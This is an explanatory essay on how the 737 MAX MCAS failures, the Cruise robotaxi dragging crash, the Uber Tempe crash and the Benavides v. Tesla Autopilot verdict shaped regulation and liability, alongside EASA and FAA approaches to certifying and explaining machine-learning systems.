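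### What the FAA's assessors and the pilots did not know

After the crashes, the FAA asked a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, with NASA, to examine how it had approved the design. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that Boeing had not kept its certification documents up to date as MCAS changed. The documents described the function in pieces, and the panel wrote, as quoted by Reuters, that MCAS was "not evaluated as a complete and integrated function".

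The FAA was also badly placed to notice. It lets some Boeing employees approve parts of a design on its behalf, and AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) described the panel's concern that the agency was too little involved to judge Boeing's proposals. Insurance Journal (2019) also reported findings that too few FAA specialists had worked on the MAX and that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of the employees acting for the FAA.

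Some FAA staff knew more about MCAS than others. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need. That group believed MCAS worked only at high speed, and agreed to leave it out of its report on training. Other FAA staff, who were assessing the aircraft's airworthiness, had heard that MCAS also worked at lower speeds. A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud.

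Airline pilots knew the least. Boeing's manuals did not explain MCAS. On most MAX aircraft, the alert meant to warn crews when the two sensors disagreed did not work, and Boeing had known this since 2017.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review panel also believed that if the FAA's technical staff had been fully aware of how MCAS worked, they would probably have demanded a special review of it, because it used the stabiliser in a new way. This is good evidence that knowing a mechanism can change a licensing decision. However, no research was needed to discover this mechanism, because Boeing's engineers had designed it and could have explained it.

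### Why the aircraft kept flying after the first crash

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. In its final report a year later, Indonesia's transport safety committee found that one angle-of-attack sensor, miscalibrated by a repair shop, was reading 21 degrees too high. MCAS had pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it. The committee listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor, Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, and the lack of any guidance on MCAS.

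The FAA and Boeing understood the essentials within days. The FAA's *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019) records that on 7 November the agency issued an emergency order giving crews a procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself. The order did not name MCAS.

In early December, FAA specialists estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life if Boeing did not change the software, assuming that 99 out of 100 crews handled the failure correctly. The agency let the aircraft continue flying, relying on the pilots' procedure to keep the risk tolerable for the months Boeing needed to write new software. A year later, the House of Representatives' transportation committee published the estimate and criticised the FAA for that decision.

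Having an explanation made the FAA less likely to ground the 737 MAX. Because the FAA thought it knew what had happened, it also thought it knew how crews could deal with it. Its explanation of MCAS was correct, but nobody had properly tested its belief that pilots could handle the failure in a cockpit full of other alarms.

### Grounding on a resemblance

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll for the two accidents to 346. China grounded its MAX fleet the next day. Its regulator pointed out that two new aircraft of the same model had crashed soon after take-off and that the accidents had some similarities. EASA followed on 12 March, reasoning that it could not exclude similar causes.

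On 12 March the FAA was still declining to ground the 737 MAX, saying that its review of the data showed no systemic problem and gave it no basis for a grounding. The next day Canada grounded the aircraft after its experts compared satellite tracks of the two flights and saw similar climbs and dives. The FAA did the same a few hours later, before investigators had read the flight recorders. Its order said that the refined satellite data, together with a piece of wreckage that showed how the crashed plane had been set up just after take-off, warranted investigation of "the possibility of a shared cause".

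The FAA had more reason to ground the 737 MAX than the resemblance between the two crashes. It already had a known fault, an estimate of 15 further crashes and a repair that Boeing had not finished. China's regulator probably knew less about MCAS, but it made the better decision by grounding the aircraft two days before the FAA did. The FAA's caution had some merit, because accidents often look alike at first, and an agency that grounded a fleet after every resemblance would strand passengers and lose the trust of airlines. But although an unnecessary grounding is expensive, an agency can lift it as soon as the evidence improves.

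### What it took to return

The MAX stayed on the ground in the United States for 20 months, against 100 days for the 787. In its *Preliminary Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the FAA went through a list of safety issues, starting with the single sensor and the repeated commands. Before it let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, it required Boeing and the airlines to make several changes:

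- MCAS now compares both sensors and switches off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes high.
- It can never move the stabiliser so far that the pilots cannot overcome it with the control column.
- Crews get a working alert when the sensors disagree, and train for the failure in a simulator.

The inquiry also uncovered two problems that had played no part in the crashes. During simulator tests in June 2019, FAA pilots found that a fault in a flight computer's microprocessor could move the stabiliser without MCAS. Boeing then changed the software so that the two flight computers check each other. It also had to separate some wiring because a short circuit there might have caused the same movement. One credible way the aircraft could crash had been enough for regulators to ground it, but before re-approving it they wanted assurance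 about every way they could think of.

Investigators have not agreed on why the Ethiopian sensor failed. In their final report in December 2022, Ethiopia's investigators blamed an electrical fault that dated from production. The NTSB publicly disagreed and thought that an object, most likely a bird, had hit the sensor. By then the MAX had been flying again for two years. As with the 787, regulators could re-approve the aircraft without knowing what started the failure because they understood what happened next. With the MAX, however, the later steps happened in software that commanded the aircraft, so the FAA needed to know exactly what the software would do with a false reading.

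### Approving software that nobody wrote line by line

People at Boeing could read every line of MCAS. Aviation's software rules depend on code being readable in this way. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and each piece of code back to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that this tracing fails for neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training and the learned weights. It also treats such networks as unpredictable, which is less convincing because a trained network normally gives the same output for the same input. The real difficulty is that nobody can identify the weights that carry out a particular requirement.

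In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA set out its substitute, *learning assurance*. Developers have to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on data not used in training. They first define the *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which the model should work. Then they show that the training data represent this range and that the model behaves acceptably throughout it.

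That last step is hard. EASA suggests dividing the domain into small cells and checking the data and the model's stability in each one, but *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) warns that this becomes a serious problem as the number of conditions grows. Ten conditions, each divided into ten ranges, make 10 billion cells.

No finite set of tests can cover a large domain completely, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out, so researchers have turned to mathematical proof. An early tool called Reluplex proved ten properties of the neural networks in a version of ACAS Xu, a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. Such a proof uses the network's weights, but it only guarantees behaviour. It doesn't explain to an engineer how the network arrives at its advice.

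### Engineers, pilots and investigators

EASA distinguishes explanations for people who build, approve or investigate a system from explanations for people who operate it. Its concept paper has nine objectives for the first kind, though some also help pilots. The last column below follows the uses EASA describes.

| Objectives | What the developer provides | Who mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 and EXP-02 | A list of people other than end users who need explanations, and what each group needs | Engineers and certifiers |
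| EXP-03 | Documented methods for explaining the model, its individual outputs, or both | Engineers and certifiers |
| EXP-04 and EXP-07 | A measure of confidence in each output, and a check that it stays within limits | Engineers and pilots |
| EXP-05 and EXP-06 | Checks that inputs stay within the domain and outputs within performance limits | Engineers and pilots |
| EXP-08 and EXP-09 | Records of those checks and of the system's operation | Investigators, airlines and the developer |

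EASA has separate objectives for explanations given to pilots, which should be understandable, relevant, valid, timely and at the right level of detail. During the emergencies, the MAX crews could have used a plain warning that their sensors disagreed, but a description of the software's calculations would have been useless. EASA expects explanations to help build pilots' trust in a system, though it notes that some, such as a warning that the system is malfunctioning, will not.

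EASA asks for enough recorded data for accident investigators working under Annex 13 to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, tell when cooperation between the pilot and the system broke down, and identify unexpected behaviour. On an aircraft, the memory that stores this data must survive a crash. The data is a record of events, and EASA does not specifically ask for the network's internal activity.

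Investigators could still use the record to test what caused the failure, as well as to reconstruct what happened. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that its proposed rules don't allow a certified system to keep learning in service. The model that flew would therefore be the same as the model on the developer's computer. Investigators could feed it the recorded inputs and change one at a time, to run the kind of causal test that Airbus ran for Qantas 72.

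### How far inside the rules go

EXP-03 is the closest EASA comes to demanding an internal mechanism. For image-recognition networks, its concept paper mentions pictures of what a network's filters respond to and maps of the parts of an image that affected an output as examples of suitable methods. But EASA calls these examples illustrative, and developers propose their own methods to meet needs they have described themselves. EASA also admits that its process may not make the inner design of a complex network transparent enough. It puts learning assurance first because it considers explanations impractical for a model whose performance nobody can vouch for.

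EASA restricts the use of machine learning where the evidence for it falls short. Aviation grades software by the harm its failure could do, and level A is for failures that could destroy the aircraft. For now EASA will not accept machine learning at levels A or B, and for models trained without labelled examples it accepts only level D, near the bottom of the scale. This protection depends on judging correctly what a failure could do. On the 737 MAX, Boeing rated MCAS "major", which corresponds to level C, so a machine-learned MCAS with the same rating might have qualified.

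The newer European texts follow this approach. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, and a second proposal will tie them to existing aviation rules. In June 2026, it released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, and to systems that act with no human present (EASA, 2026). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency is now moving towards requirements for each area of aviation.

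EASA's clearest summary of what it wants is *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026), a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators that September. It defines explainability as the information people need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. A developer could supply all of that without knowing how the model computes its outputs. The paper's suggested questions for applicants cover data, tests, the human role and monitoring in service.

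The FAA has published less detail. In *Technical Discipline*, a page on its machine-learning work, it accepts that safety cannot rest on traditional design assurance. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that keep learning in use, and holds designers and developers responsible for meeting the requirements. A US research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

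Some people want regulators to go further. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems whose processing nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical work. *Explainable AI* (2026) compares explaining a model to inspecting a structure. An explanation could reveal whether the model relies on physically meaningful features or on accidental patterns in its data. The paper concedes that a model that never failed would not need such an inspection.

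That concession doesn't weaken the case much, because no regulator can know from tests alone that a model will never fail. A network that relies on an accidental pattern may pass every test and then fail when the pattern disappears. An inspector who found the pattern would know which test was missing. The FAA could have learned how MCAS worked by asking Boeing the right question, but if MCAS had been a neural network, Boeing's engineers might not have known the answer.

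## The Cruise robotaxi crash: losing a permit over what was not disclosed

Boeing's engineers understood MCAS, but the FAA staff who might have objected to it did not. Something similar happened in San Francisco on 3 October 2023, the morning after a driverless taxi ran over a pedestrian. Cruise, a majority-owned subsidiary of General Motors that built and operated the taxi, worked out within hours that the car had dragged her along the street. The state officials who licensed Cruise's cars left a meeting about the crash without knowing this.

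Most of the public evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. The engineering firm Exponent studied the car, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel studied how Cruise's staff dealt with the authorities. Cruise (2024) published both reports in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services. Neither firm was independent in the way the NTSB is. Exponent relied on Cruise's data. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre for technology law, said that Exponent was known for working with defendants and that its published analysis was heavily redacted. Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it interviewed no regulators.

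### Twelve seconds on Fifth Street

At about 9:29 p.m. a woman began crossing Fifth Street against a red signal. She had walked through the taxi's lane and paused in the next one when a Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph without braking. It carried her on its bonnet and roof, then threw her in front of the taxi. Exponent reconstructed what followed from the taxi's cameras and sensor data.

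| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| 0.78 before | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| 0.25 before | The taxi starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 after | The taxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 after | It sets off again to pull over |
| 5.8 after | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers an immediate stop |
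| 8.8 after | The taxi comes to rest, about 20 feet further on |

Exponent concluded that the taxi probably could not have avoided hitting her. It would have had to start braking the moment she landed, and a human driver would have needed longer than that just to react. But an attentive human would have noticed the impact and stayed put. The taxi drove on because of a chain of errors:

1. To work out which side of the car had been hit, the collision software used the last tracked positions of nearby objects.
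2. Just before the impact, the only part of her in view of the relevant lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, was a raised leg bent towards the next lane. The tracked position was therefore wrong.
3. The software classified the collision as a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a milder response, which was to pull over into the outermost lane.
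4. The taxi was already in the outermost lane. Its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software did not accept the position and moved the car forward.

Exponent's published findings explain an internal mechanism, but only at the level of how parts of the software passed information to each other. Cruise used a neural network to predict how people and cars would move, and the findings don't depend on how that network computed its predictions. Engineers could find the fault by comparing one part's output with what the next part did with it.

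In the last seconds before the impact, the software repeatedly stopped recognizing the pedestrian ahead as a pedestrian. Exponent found that this did not contribute to the dragging, because after a collision the software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a person. A developer who improved only pedestrian recognition could therefore have left the fault in place, much as AECL did when it replaced the switches on the Therac-25. Outsiders can't fully check Exponent's finding, because Cruise blacked out nearly all of the detailed section on what the software did after the impact.

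The car eventually stopped because of a check on its wheels. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly told colleagues that it could otherwise have kept driving for up to 100 feet or a full block to find a place to pull over.

### What Cruise knew by breakfast

At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told colleagues in an online channel that the car appeared to have moved with the woman underneath. He had inferred this from data at the company's remote assistance centre. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where the car's movement was discussed.

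By about 9 a.m., Cruise had a rough explanation. Staff were preparing to brief the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. According to notes in Cruise's filing, a company lawyer called the movement the "biggest issue candidly" and said they would need to explain it. Wood proposed saying that the crash had been classified as a minor collision, after which the car was designed to pull over. His account was close to the one Exponent delivered ten weeks later, though he attributed the classification to the remote assistance centre and Exponent attributed it to the software. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation never established exactly what the remote staff saw.

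Cruise's staff did not volunteer any of this to NHTSA or to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued its permits. They planned to play a 45-second video and wait for questions. In the NHTSA meeting, Wood's internet connection faltered and the officials did not see the car move again. Most of the Cruise employees at the DMV meeting said they had played the whole video, but the DMV said the footage ended at the first stop. One employee told Quinn Emanuel they had heard that a colleague came out of the meeting saying "we dodged a bullet". A forensic examination of Wood's computer couldn't establish how much of the video was shown.

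That afternoon, San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials saw the same video without interruptions. They noticed the second movement, had Cruise replay the video several times and asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it. Cruise said yes. The officials could ask the right question without technical analysis because they had clearly seen what happened.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and a fixation on correcting early news reports, which had left out the Nissan. Cruise's press team kept telling reporters that the taxi had come to "a complete stop immediately after" the impact, but the stop had lasted less than a tenth of a second. The same day, engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

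### What each authority knew when it acted

| Date | Step | What the authority had | What the step turned on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2023 | NHTSA opens an investigation | The full video, since 3 October, and three other incidents involving pedestrians | The cars' behaviour |
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's permits | The full video, since 13 October, and a brief account of why the car moved | The car's behaviour and Cruise's candour |
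| 2 November 2023 | Cruise files a recall of 950 systems with NHTSA | Cruise's description of the defect and the repair | The software's mechanism |
| 1 December 2023 | The CPUC orders Cruise to show why it should escape sanctions | The full video and written answers, since 19 October | Candour |
| 26 September 2024 | NHTSA and Cruise agree a consent order with a $1.5 million penalty | Two crash reports that left out the dragging | Candour |
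| November 2024 | Cruise settles a criminal charge for $500,000 | Cruise's admission that it had filed a false record | Candour |

California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gave two grounds for stopping Cruise's commercial service. The car had moved with a person underneath it, which suggested that Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely after hitting someone. Cruise had also misrepresented safety information by failing to disclose the movement, which the DMV learned about from another agency. In a second order, on driverless testing, the DMV treated the omission as a risk to the public in its own right, because it kept officials from judging quickly whether the cars were safe.

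The DMV suspended Cruise's permit before it had a full root cause analysis. On 16 October its officials had asked why the car moved, and Cruise had replied that the collision triggered a pullover, but that answer did not prevent the suspension. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave the suspension no set length. Before it would consider lifting the suspension, the DMV asked for a root cause analysis, proof that Cruise had tested its changes, and an explanation of why the company had not shared complete data at the start. As with the 737 MAX, regulators required a fuller explanation to allow operations to resume than to stop them.

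Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound" and a direct result of how Cruise's leaders had treated the regulator. That is probably only partly right, since the DMV's first ground for suspension would have existed even if Cruise had been frank. Still, NHTSA had the full video within hours of its meeting and responded with an investigation, while the DMV waited ten days for the video and took the cars off the road. The comparison is weak evidence because the two agencies have different powers and duties, but it suggests that if Cruise had been franker, it might have kept its permit, or at least got a hearing before losing it.

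Knowing how the failure happened mattered most for the recall. Cruise told NHTSA that its collision software could make a car pull over when it should stay still, and that an update would have kept the taxi stationary on 2 October. Cruise's engineers had worked this out before Exponent finished its report.

The later penalties concerned Cruise's written crash reports. NHTSA required these to include "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise had left the first report mainly to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging, and the lawyers who saw his draft did not add it. In the ten-day report, Cruise said there was nothing new. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise also had to report regularly on its software updates, traffic violations and safety measures for at least two years.

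In the criminal case, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company had accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if Cruise kept to the terms. The admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding, ten months earlier, that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and heard only the company's side, so it was not the best judge of the company's motives.

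The CPUC fined Cruise a further $112,500, as Transport Topics reported in *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. These penalties would have been the same if the taxi had dragged the woman because of a broken brake. To impose them, the authorities needed an account of responsibility that covered who at Cruise knew about the dragging and what the company then put in its reports.

The fines were small compared with the other consequences. Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

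### Tempe: a detailed mechanism and a human cause

Authorities look at a company's conduct even when it has not hidden anything, as they did after a crash that preceded Cruise's. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

Investigators recovered a detailed record of the software's outputs, which the NTSB set out in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It labelled her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian. When a label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. Streetsblog USA quoted the NTSB's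 conclusion that the system therefore could not predict her path correctly. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reported that the system also wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software identified a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. The car could no longer stop in time, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to soften a collision. The system relied on the operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

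The NTSB still gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road. It said Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and failure to guard against their complacency contributed to the crash, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Transport Topics (2019) reported that Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, called the errors of both the system and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem".

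The NTSB reasoned that a system under development will make mistakes, so the danger depends on the safeguards in place to catch them. Uber had removed several. It had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its system was driving, and cut the crew from two operators to one. It also rarely checked the recordings from the cameras it had on the operators. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

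The NTSB had a detailed account of the software's errors, but none of its six recommendations was to change how the software labelled objects. They dealt with safety management at Uber and with how federal and state authorities oversee testing. Uber had already made technical changes by then, which gave the NTSB less reason to ask for more, but investigators still found more to correct in the organisation than in the software.

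That reasoning applies less well to Cruise's taxi, which had nobody on board to catch a mistake. Without a human driver, either the software has to be right or another automatic safeguard has to work. When there is a driver, courts have to divide responsibility between the driver and the manufacturer, as a Florida jury later did in a case about Tesla's Autopilot.

### What vehicle regulators require now

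At the time of the Cruise crash, NHTSA required a first report within one day, an update on the tenth day, and further updates if a company learned anything material. In 2025 it extended the first deadline to five days for serious crashes. The reports describe events, and a company can comply without giving a root cause.

A gap in California's rules made the DMV depend on what Cruise chose to tell it. The state's crash form had space for a narrative, but Cruise understood it to apply only to vehicles running under a testing permit. The taxi was running under a commercial permit, so Cruise did not file the form. The state's 2012 law on self-driving cars required them to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, which would cover the Nissan's impact but not the dragging. Cruise's cameras recorded the dragging anyway.

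Britain has chosen to separate safety investigations of self-driving cars from blame, as aviation does, and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives these investigations to statutory inspectors. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information, and the offence is more serious if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. Under such a system, Cruise's engineers could have explained the collision software to inspectors while the company still faced prosecution for what it left out of its reports. The government plans to implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows whether companies will be open with inspectors when another authority can prosecute them.

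In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, after a video showed one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. As with Cruise, the regulator acted on a record of what the car had done without waiting to learn why, though concealment was not the main issue this time. Waymo updated its software and filed a recall in December, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had continued to pass its buses illegally after the update. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. The new violations showed that the repair had not fully worked, but Waymo's engineers had to find out what the software was still getting wrong before they could make a better one.

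## Benavides v. Tesla: what injured people and a jury needed

A regulator with doubts about a car can order it off the road, but someone the car has injured has to go to court, often against a company that holds most of the evidence. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a 2019 crash. The plaintiffs won without establishing why the car detected an obstacle but didn't brake. A new European law will make it easier for claimants to win without that kind of explanation.

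### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers within a lane and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. It limited the car to 45 mph on this unlit two-lane road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and doing 62. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he dropped his phone during a call to an airline and bent down to pick it up. The car ran through a stop sign at the junction where the road ended and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

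The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, lists the facts that neither side disputed. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no warning of them and never applied its emergency brakes. About 1.65 seconds before the impact, Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert but no stated cause. McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He settled with the victims separately, and their case against Tesla continued.

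### What the plaintiffs had to prove

People who sue over an injury in *negligence* have to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, which applies to products, they have to prove that the product was defective, however careful the maker was. In both cases, they also have to prove that the carelessness or defect caused harm, and how much. They usually have to show that each of these is more likely than not.

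Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon made four claims. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation, as Stempel (2025) reported in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, and the plaintiffs had no evidence of one, according to WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, a law firm's commentary written from the defence side. Manufacturing-defect claims will seldom suit AI systems, because copies of a program are normally identical. The other two claims, defective design and failure to warn, went to the jury.

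Florida has two tests for a defective design, and a product is defective if it fails either one. A product fails the *consumer-expectations test* if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended or in a foreseeable way. It fails the *risk-utility test* if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The plaintiffs alleged three defects.

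| Alleged defect | The plaintiffs' main evidence | Tesla's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers could use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for | The owner's manual, and a Cadillac that prevented this | Only one model in 2019 had such a limit, and it was a hands-free system |
| Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive | The car's log of McGee's earlier lapses | The car sensed his hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds |
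| The car did not brake or sound a warning | Data showing that it had detected the Tahoe and a pedestrian | No car sold in 2019 would have stopped |

The first two defects concern what Tesla let drivers do. Its manual said that Autopilot's steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads. The car could identify the class of road from GPS, and Tesla already used this information to restrict speed. Tesla could also have used it to prevent drivers from using Autopilot on other roads.

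The plaintiffs' engineer, Alan Moore, relied on the log for his argument about attentiveness. A driver who got three warnings received a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He would pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and have Autopilot running again after two and a half minutes on average. He had already done this once on the night of the crash. Moore argued that if each strikeout had brought a week's suspension, either Autopilot would have been off that night or McGee would have driven more carefully to avoid losing it. Tesla objected that a longer penalty would have changed the timing of all the earlier strikeouts, so nobody could know if Autopilot would have been off. Bloom called this persuasive, but ruled that an expert does not have to be certain. She also noted that Tesla itself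 had since introduced a week's suspension.

The third alleged defect involved the car's internal workings most directly. Moore thought the car had probably failed to brake because of the angle of the Tahoe, the lighting, visual noise, the car's speed and a lack of information about lanes and free space. In a footnote, Bloom wrote that this admission did not affect whether the jury could hear Moore's opinion. The plaintiffs' other expert, Mary Cummings, could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or the brakes had failed independently. The plaintiffs' lawyers called the relationship between the systems "opaque" because complex algorithms ran them. The two sides also disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking. Bloom left that question to the jury, since the plaintiffs only had to show that a reasonable consumer would have expected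 the car to brake or warn.

Her ruling decided what the jury could hear, but we can't tell from it what the jury believed. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers that jurors accepted the first two theories. If so, the verdict didn't depend on why the software failed to brake.

Causation was the weakest part of the case, and it depended mostly on McGee's behavior. Both experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone and crashed in a car without Autopilot. Other drivers run that stop sign too. Settling the question would have required knowing how McGee would have behaved if Autopilot had been unavailable, which nobody could have learned from research on Tesla's neural networks.

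### The data Tesla said it did not have

The plaintiffs needed a good event record, and it took them more than five years to get one. In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui report that right after the crash, the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" containing what its cameras had detected to Tesla's servers. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice.

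Two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data for him and told him it was corrupted. For years Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the snapshot. In 2024 their lawyers recovered the computers from the police and hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who collects data from wrecked Teslas. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to check its contents. The hacker objected because the computer might update itself when it started and overwrite evidence. He worked from a forensic copy instead and found the key data within minutes.

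Tesla later said the snapshot had been on its servers all along, although a manager on its Autopilot team had testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the server copy. Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she made the company pay what the plaintiffs had spent retrieving the data.

The hacker turned the data into a video that the lawyers played for the jury. The car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and then a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 mph, those distances left roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The car's planned path went straight through the Tahoe. Tesla's lawyer said the video proved an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs' lawyer said it proved the car could have warned McGee that the road was ending. Both points can be true, and the jury could weigh them without knowing how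 the network had recognised a pedestrian.

### Warnings and promises

Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn McGee because every driver knows that not watching the road is dangerous. Bloom thought the question was instead whether relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was obviously dangerous, and she found that reasonable people could disagree.

She based this largely on what Tesla had told the public. NHTSA had concluded that the name "Autopilot" was misleading. In a Tesla survey in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. A company video claimed the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", but Tesla had staged parts of it. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said the radar gave the car "superhuman sensors" and that the car should not hit anything dense, even an alien spaceship.

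There was no evidence that McGee had seen the video or heard Musk. Tesla (2025) therefore argued in its post-trial motion that Musk's statements were irrelevant and had prejudiced the jury. This is a fair objection to the idea that the statements misled McGee, but Bloom had let the jury hear some of them as evidence of what an ordinary consumer would expect. Tesla had a stronger point about the owner's manual, which McGee admitted he had never read. In Florida, an inadequate warning usually cannot be the cause of an injury if nobody read it. The plaintiffs replied that the manual was hard to find because it existed only on the car's touchscreen.

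### A third of the fault

The jury deliberated for about seven hours. It put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to Singleton Schreiber, the plaintiffs' law firm. It valued the harm at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owed about $43 million of that, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

Being bystanders helped the victims a great deal in court. As Marquette Law School points out, if McGee had sued Tesla over his own injuries, he would have recovered nothing in most states under the same split of fault.

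To award punitive damages, the jury had to find more than a defect. The instruction on gross negligence, quoted in Hanson Bridgett (2025), required conduct so reckless that it amounted to a conscious disregard for people's lives or safety. The judge also told jurors to consider how much Tesla had known of the danger, so they needed an account of responsibility. In 2017 the NTSB had recommended that carmakers restrict systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for, and Tesla had not replied. Tesla had also recorded McGee's strikeouts without doing much about them.

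The missing data may have counted against Tesla too. Bloom ruled that the jury could not use it as a ground for punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs argue that it showed Tesla knew the car was defective. Cummings told the press that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a "cover up". She was not on the jury, so this is an informed guess. If she is right, Tesla paid for how it handled evidence as well as for its design, as Cruise did.

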